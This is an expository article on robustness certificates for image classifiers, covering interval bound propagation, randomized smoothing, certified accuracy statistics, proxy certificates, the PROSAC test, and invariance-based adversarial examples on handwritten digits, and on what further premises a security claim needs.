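# From Robustness Certificates to Security Claims about Machine-Learning Systems

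## What a robustness certificate states and what a security claim needs

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output stays the same under every change of a stated kind and size. The change is usually to one input, such as a photograph to be classified, though some certificates cover changes to the training set. Researchers turned to certificates in the late 2010s because neural networks remain vulnerable to attackers, who can often cause a wrong answer by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice.

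People who run such models usually want to assert more than a certificate establishes. For example, the operator of a filter for prohibited images wants to assert that users will not get such images past it. This is a security claim, a statement that a running system resists specified attackers to a specified degree over a specified period. A certificate can support a security claim only if further premises connecting the two are also true.

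### Adversarial examples, threat models and distances

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by very little, to make a model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard example, a picture of a panda. The network labels the original correctly but gives a different label to an altered copy that looks identical to a person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces such inputs to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to make them for neural networks. The method computes how the model's scores respond to a small change in each pixel, then changes the pixels in the direction that favours a wrong label.

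Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker can do, so a defence needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. In a threat model for the panda picture, the attacker might want any label other than "panda", know the network's structure and all its parameters (a "white-box" attacker), and be able to change the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255.

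The limit of 8 levels is a distance, and most work in the field measures distance in one of two ways. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a three-pixel image changes from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.3), with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the l-infinity distance is 0.2 and the l2 distance is √(0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.22.

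The two measures nearly agree for three pixels but differ widely for a photograph. An l-infinity limit lets an attacker change every pixel by the full limit at once, while an l2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. An l2 distance of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that a proof in one measure can leave a system open to an attacker who works in another.

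### The definition

Let f be a classifier, x an input and r a radius in some measure of distance. A certificate for x at radius r establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The certified radius of x is the largest r that the certificate covers. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, separate two properties here. A certificate must be sound, which means that no input within the radius receives a different label. It may also be complete, which means that some input just beyond the radius does receive a different label, so that nobody could have certified more. Most methods give up completeness. If such a method fails to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable, or the method may simply be too coarse to find the proof.

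The definition is appealing because of the word "every". An ordinary test of a defence shows only that particular attacks failed, and such tests have a poor record. NIST's review describes a single study that circumvented 13 published defences. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gave an early certified result. It trained a small network to read handwritten digits and proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the network's error on the test images above 35%. The error without any attack was 4.2%. The gap between the two figures reflects both real vulnerability and the looseness of the proof, and the certificate alone does not show how much is due to each.

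### Proof by computing bounds

Neural network verification means proving by computation that a network's output has some property for every input in a region. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value.

The network has two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two labels, "cat" and "dog". Its first layer computes u₁ = x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = x₁ + x₂. A standard operation called ReLU then replaces any negative value with zero. The cat score is the sum of the two results, the dog score is always 1, and the network outputs the label with the higher score. For the input (0.8, 0.3), the first layer gives 0.5 and 1.1, so the cat score is 1.6 and the label is "cat".

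Now suppose that an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, which is an l-infinity radius of 0.1.

1. The pixel x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. The difference u₁ is smallest when x₁ is at its lowest and x₂ at its highest, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The sum u₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.3.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
4. The cat score lies between 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 and 0.7 + 1.3 = 2.0.

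The lowest possible cat score, 1.2, is above the dog score of 1, so the calculation is a certificate that no permitted change can turn the label into "dog". *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule for a layer of any size. The midpoints of the ranges pass through the layer's weights as usual, and the half-widths pass through the absolute values of the weights. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

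At radius 0.2, the same steps give a cat score between 0.8 and 2.4, and the proof fails even though the network is still robust. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the cat score is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁, which is at least 1.2 for x₁ ≥ 0.6. The interval calculation pairs the lowest u₁ with the lowest u₂, although the first requires x₂ = 0.5 and the second requires x₂ = 0.1. It therefore certifies robustness only up to a radius of 0.15, while the true limit is 0.3.

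There are two ways to tighten the bound. Gowal and colleagues put it into the training objective and found that networks adapt until the coarse bound becomes fairly tight. The other way is to split the input range and bound each piece separately, which is called branch-and-bound. If we cut the range of x₂ at radius 0.2 into four equal pieces and repeat the calculation for each, the lowest cat score is 1.1 in every piece, which is enough for the certificate. However, the number of pieces can grow very quickly. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that complete verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

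Verification tools now compete every year. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with bounds that are linear functions of the input. With such bounds, x₂ would cancel in the toy network, as it should. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes each test as one network, one property and one time limit. The property might be the robustness of a single digit image at a single radius. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which reflects how much soundness matters to the people who build these tools.

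### Proof by adding noise

Randomized smoothing replaces the original classifier f with a new one, g. Given an input, g makes many copies, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs f on them and returns the most common label. This requires no analysis of the network's interior. Small adversarial changes have little effect on the result because the noise is much larger.

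Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change g can withstand. Let p be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the top label. Then g returns that label for every input within an l2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution: Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

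The formula follows from a worst-case argument. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know from the votes around x only that f gives the top label to at least a share p of the original cloud, not where the copies that f labels differently lie. In the worst case, they all lie on the side towards which the attacker pushes, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The top label's share in the shifted cloud is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that no one can certify a larger radius from the votes alone, since for any larger change there is some classifier with the same votes whose smoothed label flips.

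Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the top label. The observed share is 0.99, but the true probability could be a little lower, so the calculation uses a statistical lower bound, which is 0.98899 at an error probability of 0.001. The inverse normal value of that bound is 2.290, and multiplying it by σ gives a certified radius of about 1.15. An attacker who moves the image by 0.5 can lower the top label's probability to about 90% at worst, and one who moves it by the full radius can lower it to 50%.

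A radius of 1.15 can seem large or small depending on how the attacker distributes the change. It allows a change of about 9 brightness levels in each of 1,000 pixel values, but less than one level each when spread over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

The radius grows as more of the copies receive the same label, up to a limit of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example. The limit exists because the lower bound on the probability is still slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label. Drawing more copies raises the limit only slowly, and adding more noise raises it but makes the images harder to classify.

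A smoothing certificate therefore has an error probability. In the example, the sampling procedure has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a radius within which g changes its label. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method without random sampling, argues that even this much uncertainty rules smoothing out where a guarantee must be absolute. That is correct, but the error probability can be made much smaller with little reduction in the radius. With the same 99,000 votes, lowering it to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 1.145 to about 1.135.

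Because the method uses only the classifier's answers, it extends to systems that are not classifiers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that take an image and a question and answer in text. A second model classifies each answer as "harmful" or "harmless", and the majority verdict serves as the label. The certificate covers changes to the image while the text of the question stays fixed.

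### Certified accuracy and abstention

A certificate establishes that a label is constant, which a classifier can achieve without being accurate. One that labels every picture "cat" has an unlimited certified radius at every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies to at least a given radius. This share cannot rise as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time, the best smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0.

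For the remaining inputs, the model can be designed either to give its label without a certificate or to abstain, that is, refuse to give a label. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the lower bound on the top label's probability does not exceed one half. Their prediction procedure, which takes less computation and predicts a label without computing a radius, abstains when the vote is too close to determine the top label. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies of each picture and 1% of the time with 10,000.

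*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard way to use certificates in operation. The system tries to certify each input as it arrives, uses the label if the attempt succeeds, and abstains otherwise. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force the predictor to abstain at a high rate by crafting changes just inside the certified radius that leave the vote almost evenly split. This attack produces no wrong labels, but the system stops giving answers, and an operator who has promised a working service has to count that as a failure too.

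### The form of a security claim

Safety engineers have long used assurance cases to support claims about whole systems with an argument and evidence. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a standard that requires the claim to concern "a defined application in a defined environment". For machines that act in the physical world, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for the top-level claim to specify the system and model versions, tasks, operating conditions and acceptable risk, among other things.

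A claim of this form for an invented image filter could read:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, version 4.2 of the upload filter will let through at most 1 in 1,000 of the prohibited images that account holders submit. Account holders can see each decision, can submit up to 50 images a day, and can edit an image in any way that leaves the prohibited content recognisable.

A certificate for the same filter could read:

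> The smoothed classifier returns "prohibited" for every image within an l2 distance of 1.145 from this image x. The procedure that produced this statement errs with a probability of at most 0.001.

| | Certificate | Security claim |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | a classifier, as a mathematical function | the running filter, with its rules for uploads |
| Inputs | one image and its close surroundings | all prohibited images that arrive in six months |
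| Permitted changes | any change up to the radius | any edit that keeps the content recognisable |
| Attempts | no limit, as long as each stays within the radius | up to 50 a day for each account |
| What would refute it | one image within the radius with another label | more than 1 in 1,000 prohibited images let through |

Within its radius, the certificate is the stronger statement, because it allows no exceptions and holds however much the attacker knows. But it applies only around one input, x, and does not cover a second prohibited image elsewhere. Even an altered copy inside the radius has less protection than x. A copy at distance 0.9 from x keeps its label, but the proof for x guarantees that label only within a further 0.245 of the copy.

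The radius is also fixed in advance, in a distance measure chosen for mathematical convenience, and attackers have no reason to stay within it. NIST reports a case involving a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods of the research literature. Such changes can move an image far beyond any radius in the examples above.

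Figures such as certified accuracy cover many inputs, but they are estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures, so their 49% has a margin of sampling error of about four percentage points either way, and it describes pictures like those in ImageNet. The guarantee from Zargarbashi and colleagues is itself an average of this sort. Their substitute for a smoothing certificate, which needs less computation, bounds the share of future inputs that it approves even though an attack has flipped the label. The bound assumes that the inputs, before any attack, come from the same source as a calibration sample. It does not hold separately for each input, class or subgroup, so an attacker who can find a weak subgroup can choose every input from it.

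Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. NIST observes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs, so a security claim about a model has to be assembled from parts. When one part is a certificate, the others are premises of the following kinds.

- The inputs that reach the running system resemble the test inputs, or the system computes a certificate for each input as it arrives.
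- The radius is large enough to cover the changes that attackers would make, and small enough that no change within it alters the true label.
- The certified label is correct, which, as Cullen and colleagues stress, the certificate itself does not establish.
- Attackers start from a natural input, one that arose without manipulation, and stay near it.
- The protection extends to the starting inputs that attackers would choose, however untypical these are.
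- Attackers have too few attempts to profit from rare failures, among them the certificates' own error probability, which accumulates over many queries.
- Attackers have not altered the training data, or have altered no more of it than a separate certificate against such poisoning covers.
- The deployed program computes the function that the proof describes, even though computers round the real numbers on which most proofs rely.

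## From test images to incoming images in a smoothed ImageNet classifier

A certified accuracy helps an operator only if incoming images resemble the test images. The ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues built in 2019 is a good example to examine because later work usually starts from it. Its certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 was 49%. Without an attack, it labelled 67% of the test images correctly, so another 18% had the right label but no certificate of that size. Larger radii need more noise, so the best classifier at radius 3.0 labelled only 44% of unaltered images correctly.

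### Certified accuracy on ImageNet since 2019

Smoothing works only if the underlying network can recognise noisy pictures, and a network trained only on clean ones usually cannot. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy pictures. The best later results come from putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary network. The denoiser is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It estimates and subtracts the noise in each copy before the ordinary network classifies it. The smoothing theorem still applies because it holds for any classifier, and the denoiser and the network together count as one. Carlini and colleagues, who introduced this method in 2022, reported a certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5.

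Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser's imperfect noise estimates weaken the method, because they make the denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. They searched for the noise that most degrades the classifier's performance after denoising, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best l2 results then achieved on ImageNet and two smaller datasets.

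*LipNeXt*, the method without random sampling, uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes. If the scores can change by at most K per unit of distance, the certified radius is the network's score margin divided by K. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare the figures for *LipNeXt* with their own measurements of smoothed classifiers.

| Classifier | l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Certificate |
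|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy pictures, σ = 0.25 (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.5 | 49% | 0.1% error probability |
| Ordinary network behind a denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 0.5 | 71% | with an error probability |
| Vision transformer behind a denoiser, σ = 0.5 (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | 0.5 | 51.6% | 0.1% error probability |
| Network trained on noisy pictures, σ = 0.5 (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | 0.14 | 56.1% | 0.1% error probability |
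| *LipNeXt*, 2 billion parameters | 0.14 | 41.2% | no error probability |

Both systems combine a denoiser with a pretrained network, so the gap between 71% and 51.6% shows how much the result depends on the configuration. Removing the error probability also seems to reduce accuracy. At radius 0.14, the deterministic network scores about 15 points lower than a much smaller smoothed one, although the two differ in more than the type of proof.

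Reported improvements can be hard to compare with such figures. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii from adding more noise to some pixels than to others. The gain is relative, so it would turn 10% into about 28%. Unequal noise also changes the shape of the certified region. If one pixel gets half the usual noise and another gets twice as much, the region reaches half as far along the first and twice as far along the second for the same votes. The guaranteed l2 radius depends on the smallest noise level, so a large region can have a small radius. Percentages are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same radius and the same kind of region.

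### The sampling error

Of the 500 pictures that Cohen and colleagues tested, about 245 had a correct label and a radius of at least 0.5. If each picture is an independent draw from a larger population, the standard error of the 49% is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 500) = 0.0224.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 percentage points, either way, from 44.6% to 53.4%. The certificates' own error probability adds very little to this uncertainty. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being faulty, so the expected number of faulty ones among the 245 is at most 0.25.

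Researchers use small samples because certification is slow. Certifying each ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, or about 15 hours for all 500. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 9,600 pictures and 12 days on the same hardware. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified only 250 pictures, each from a different class, so 750 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no picture in the sample. Its margin of error can reach 6.2 points.

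The margins also matter when comparing systems. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,048 ImageNet pictures, which gives a margin of about 2.2 points. Their 51.6% is 2.6 points higher than the 49% from 2019, but the margin on that difference is about 4.9 points, so we can't conclude from these two figures alone that the newer system is better.

These intervals describe only the population the researchers sampled. Suppose half of that population consists of easy pictures, with a certified accuracy of 80%, and half of hard ones, with 18%, for an average of 49%. If the running system receives four hard pictures for every easy one, its certified accuracy is 30.4%, far below the interval. A larger test sample would only estimate accuracy on the wrong mixture more precisely. An attacker who sends only hard pictures lowers the figure to 18% without altering any of them.

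A certificate that the system computes for each incoming image does not have this problem, because it holds for that image wherever the image came from. But the operator still cannot predict how many images will receive one.

### Differences between classes

Certified accuracy varies between kinds of pictures. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) applied smoothing to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with attacks of l2 size 0.5. Ordinary and certified error were both high for cats and dogs and relatively low for cars and ships. An operator who mainly receives pictures of pets should therefore expect worse results than the average.

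Adding noise can widen these gaps. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) compared the accuracy of the best and worst classes at different noise levels and found that the difference increased with the noise, even as the certified radii grew. The choice of σ therefore partly determines which classes the system classifies well.

Robustness can also differ between groups that are not classes, such as groups of people in a face-recognition system. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) compares the robustness of different groups using the certified radius of each input. But smaller radii do not prove that a group is more vulnerable, because its inputs may just be harder to certify.

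For ImageNet, the usual samples are far too small to reveal such differences. With 500 images and 1,000 classes, most classes have one image or none. Even 50 images per class would leave a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points for each class.

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) proves a bound on the worst class's error, using a confusion matrix that records how often noisy pictures of each class receive each wrong label. Its method trains the network to reduce the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which also improves the worst class's certified accuracy. A worst-class bound is more useful for a security claim than an average because it still holds when the proportions of the classes change, though not when the pictures within a class change, for example from photographs to drawings of cats.

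### Why the average certified radius misleads

Many papers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a useless classifier can score very well on this metric.

The example has two equally common classes and noise with σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same label, so it is right on half the inputs. The other gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its smoothed version is always right. With 100 noisy copies per input, the better classifier has a slightly higher average radius, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 copies, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.913 against 0.909, and this remains true for any larger number. At the usual 100,000 copies,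 the constant classifier's average is about 1.9, while the better classifier's can never exceed 1.28.

This is because the radius grows steeply when nearly all copies receive the same label. Raising the top label's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. An input gains the same amount when its probability rises from 0 to 0.76, which changes its label from wrong to right. In the extreme case, an improvement on an easy input counts more than 1,000 times as much as the same improvement on a hard one.

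This has affected how researchers train classifiers. Sun and colleagues compared plain training on noisy pictures with several methods that had raised the average radius. Those methods all did worse than plain training on hard inputs, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then deliberately discarded hard pictures during training, gave more weight to easy ones, and searched for difficult noise on the easy ones, which produced the highest average radius so far on CIFAR-10. An operator should therefore give little weight to the average radius and ask for certified accuracy at the radius that matters, or for the full distribution of the top label's probability, as Sun and colleagues recommend.

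### Ordinary changes in the incoming images

The population can change without an attacker, as when fog covers a camera or users buy new phones. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) tested smoothed classifiers on damaged versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The average certified radius, the paper's measure of robustness, fell by up to 56% for damage of low to middle frequency, which means changes that vary gradually across a picture, as fog does. The 56% is not the share of pictures that lost a certificate.

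The smoothing theorem remains true for these pictures, so a foggy picture can receive a valid certificate for a wrong label.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves a limit on how far a classifier's accuracy can fall when the population of images changes. The limit depends on the Wasserstein distance between the old and new populations, which is the smallest average distance the old images would have to move to become the new ones. A few images can change a lot if the average change is small. The operator has to know an upper limit for this distance before the new images arrive. That is plausible for a known effect such as a colour shift, but much harder for images of new subjects.

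### PROSAC: testing a model against a named attack

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) draws a conclusion about a whole population of inputs by attacking a sample. The attacker can choose the attack's settings, such as its number of steps. For a given choice of settings, the adversarial risk is the probability that the model labels a random input correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. R* is the highest adversarial risk across the settings available to the attacker.

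A model is (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a test that a model with R* above α would pass with probability at most ζ. Feng and colleagues set α to 10% and ζ to 5%.

1. The tester chooses an attack, a distance measure, the largest permitted change and a list of settings.
2. The tester draws n labelled inputs independently from the population and keeps them apart from the training data. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures.
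3. The tester attacks all n inputs with one choice of settings and counts the successes, k.
4. The tester computes a p-value, which is small if k successes would be surprisingly few for a model whose true risk exceeds α.
5. The tester repeats this for the other settings and keeps the largest p-value. The model passes if this value is at most ζ.

The p-value is the smaller of two bounds:

p = min{exp(−n·h), e·P(B ≤ k)}.

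B is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α, and e is about 2.718. With a = k/n, the quantity h is a·ln(a/α) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − α)), which grows as the observed rate falls below α. For 1,000 pictures and the limits above, the model passes if the attack succeeds on 80 pictures, which gives a p-value of 0.048, but fails if it succeeds on 81. The attack must therefore succeed on at most 8% of the sample for us to conclude that it succeeds on at most 10% of the population.

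Trying many settings does not weaken the guarantee, because the model has to pass under all of them. But it takes time, so Feng and colleagues use a search algorithm that predicts which settings will give the highest p-value and tries those. Because the search can miss the worst settings, the formal guarantee requires a stricter threshold than ζ.

PROSAC assumes that attackers use the chosen attack with one of the listed settings, which a robustness certificate does not assume. If an attacker uses a better attack, the result no longer limits the attacker's success. This is a serious weakness because new attacks have repeatedly broken published defences. The test also assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the sample, so, like certified accuracy, it fails when the mix of inputs changes.

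The definition of risk counts only inputs that the model labels correctly before the attack, so a model that mislabels every input has zero risk and passes. An operator therefore has to report ordinary accuracy alongside the result.

Ordinary statistics can extend a count of certificates from a sample to a population, although Feng and colleagues describe certificates as limited to a sample, in contrast to their own population guarantee. From 245 successes in 500 images, we can be 95% confident that the classifier of Cohen and colleagues is correct and certified on at least about 45% of the population. This covers every attack within the radius but leaves up to about 55% of inputs without protection. PROSAC can support a much lower failure rate because it considers far fewer attacks.

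### Proxy certificates: bounding false approvals

Zargarbashi and colleagues use a proxy certificate, which takes less computation than the smoothing certificate it replaces. It approves or rejects each input with a quick check and covers every attack within a radius. However, it limits only the average share of false approvals, in which an attack has changed the label. They usually set this limit, α, to 5%.

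The operator first calibrates the check on a few hundred unlabelled images.

1. The operator collects n images from the source that will supply future images before any attack.
2. For each image, the operator runs the full smoothing certificate at the chosen radius r, with about 2,000 noisy copies. An image that passes cannot lead to a false approval, because no attack within r can change its label.
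3. The operator adds noise once more to each image and records the network's score for the image's label.
4. The operator looks for the lowest threshold at which few uncertified images score above it. If k of them do, (k + 1)/(n + 1) must not exceed a reduced limit, α_r. The extra 1 counts the next, unseen image as a false approval.

When an image arrives, the system labels it by a vote over 50 noisy copies. It then makes one more noisy copy and approves the label if that copy's score is above the threshold. This takes 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000.

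The limit has to be lower than α because an attacker can also push up the score. By the same worst-case argument as in the smoothing theorem, moving an image by r can raise the probability of approval from α_r to at most α if

α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

For α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, α_r is 1.6%. With 500 calibration images, at most seven uncertified ones may score above the threshold. At r = 0.5, α_r falls to 0.41%, and the operator needs at least 244 calibration images before the check can approve anything.

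The proxy needs fewer runs but approves fewer images. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the full certificate approved 70% of the images and the proxy 56%, with a measured false-approval rate of 2.3%. At radius 0.5, with the vision transformer, the full certificate approved 68% and the proxy 38%. The operator can recover the missed approvals by running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, which at radius 0.14 still reduced the average number of runs from 2,000 to 829.

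The 5% is a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, false approvals made up 2.8% of all inputs but 6% of approvals. For pictures of cats and deer, they made up about 12% of approvals. These counts include every approved picture that the full certificate had rejected, so actual label changes may be rarer.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 500 images and no attack, the false-approval rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 5.0%, but it typically varied by about 0.9 percentage points from one set to another. An operator calibrates with one set and cannot tell whether its false-approval rate is above or below the average.

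The method assumes that the calibration images and the future images, before any attack, are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. An attacker may therefore alter an image within the radius but may not influence which images arrive. Zargarbashi and colleagues state this restriction, and their measurements show that the rate of false approvals depends on which images arrive. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the calibration allowed false approvals on 2.97% of unattacked inputs, but the rate was 10 to 11% among images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, just above the threshold. Someone who submitted only such images would get false approvals at more than three times the allowed rate without altering any of them.

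If the population changes for ordinary reasons, Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating with a few recent images, which need no labels. This works when the recent images are clean. In a system under attack, some of them may come from the attacker, and the operator needs a way to keep those out of the calibration set.

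## Choosing the radius for a verified digit recogniser

A certified radius can be too large, although researchers usually treat a larger one as a better result. If a change within the radius turns the pictured object into something else, the model's label should change, but the certificate guarantees that it won't. A well-known certified network for reading handwritten digits has this problem.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the network. It classifies digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of white digits on a black background, and its training combined interval propagation with tighter linear bounds. For 87.9% of the test images, the best version provably gives the correct label under every l-infinity change of up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It mislabels 9.5%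 of the images under a standard attack, so the proof is fairly tight, with the error under the worst possible changes between 9.5% and 12.1%.

A limit of 0.4 lets an attacker darken a white pixel to 0.6 and lighten a black one to 0.4. At 0.5, the attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could have certificates for digits from two different classes.

### Changing the digit within the radius

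In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes within the limit that make people see a different digit. Their automated method has four steps.

1. Take a test image and choose a target label that suits its shape. For a 1, the target is always a 4 or a 7.
2. Make many versions of the training images with the target label by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 pixels, and slightly shearing and resizing them. These operations should not change which digit a person sees.
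3. Pick the version closest to the test image.
4. Move every pixel of the test image towards that version, by at most 0.4.

The missing strokes of the new digit then appear in grey, and the unwanted strokes of the old one fade. The method doesn't use a model, so the same images can test any classifier. Tramèr and colleagues made 100 images this way. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

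Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a digit other than the original. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling cannot explain the results.

| l-infinity radius | Best certified accuracy (Zhang and colleagues) | Human label changed, automated | Human label changed, by hand |
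|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.2 | 95.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.3 | 93.0% | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues ran the certified network on the images altered by up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically, its label matched the original test label 96% of the time but the new human label only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 altered by hand, it matched the human label 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. A model that ignored every alteration would score about the same, because people changed their answer for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The samples are small, with margins of error of about nine points, but both rates of agreement with the human labels are far below the certified 87.9%.

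Other robust models also did badly. On the automatically generated images that people labelled differently from the originals, an undefended network matched the new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence with 60% accuracy at this radius by the usual measure, matched it 8% of the time.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how a defence can make a classifier miss changes that a person sees. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white, with the threshold at 0.5. This makes it very robust, because a change of 0.4 cannot push a fully black or white pixel across the threshold. But if an attacker draws a new stroke at brightness 0.4, the rounding erases it before the network processes the image, while a person still sees it.

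### Why the proof is still correct

Let f(x) be the model's label for an image x, and O(x) the label that people give it. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversarial example within a distance ε of a correctly classified image x.

- A **sensitivity-based adversarial example** is an image x* with f(x*) ≠ f(x). Calling this an error assumes that the true label has not changed.
- An **invariance-based adversarial example** is an image x* with f(x*) = f(x), although people now recognise a different class, so that O(x*) ≠ O(x).

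The certificate rules out sensitivity-based examples within 0.4 of a certified digit. It concerns only f, so no human labelling experiment can refute it. The security claim is that the network will classify digits correctly however an attacker changes them within 0.4. This also requires that O(x′) = O(x) for every image x′ within the radius, which the experiment shows is false.

The size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true label is

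ε*(x) = min{‖Δ‖ : people assign x + Δ to another class}.

If the model labels x correctly and the certified radius is at least ε*(x), the certificate implies that the model is wrong somewhere within the radius. The handmade images show that ε*(x) is at most 0.4 for 44 of the 50 digits. In an image filter, a large certified radius around a harmless picture could be dangerous. If an attacker can draw prohibited content into the picture without leaving that radius, the certificate guarantees that the filter will let the altered picture through.

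Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* and set no limit on how much the input could change. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, from its final values to the exact input. A thousand of these values are class scores, and the rest have no effect on the label. If we combine the class scores of a dog picture with the remaining values of a bus picture and run the network backwards, we get an image that looks like a bus but has exactly the class scores of the dog picture.

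Tramèr and colleagues added the distance limit because, without it, any 8 that a model misreads as a 3 would count as an altered 3. They also excluded images in which people recognise no class. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies such cases, in which large visible changes make the object unrecognisable to people but do not change the model's label.

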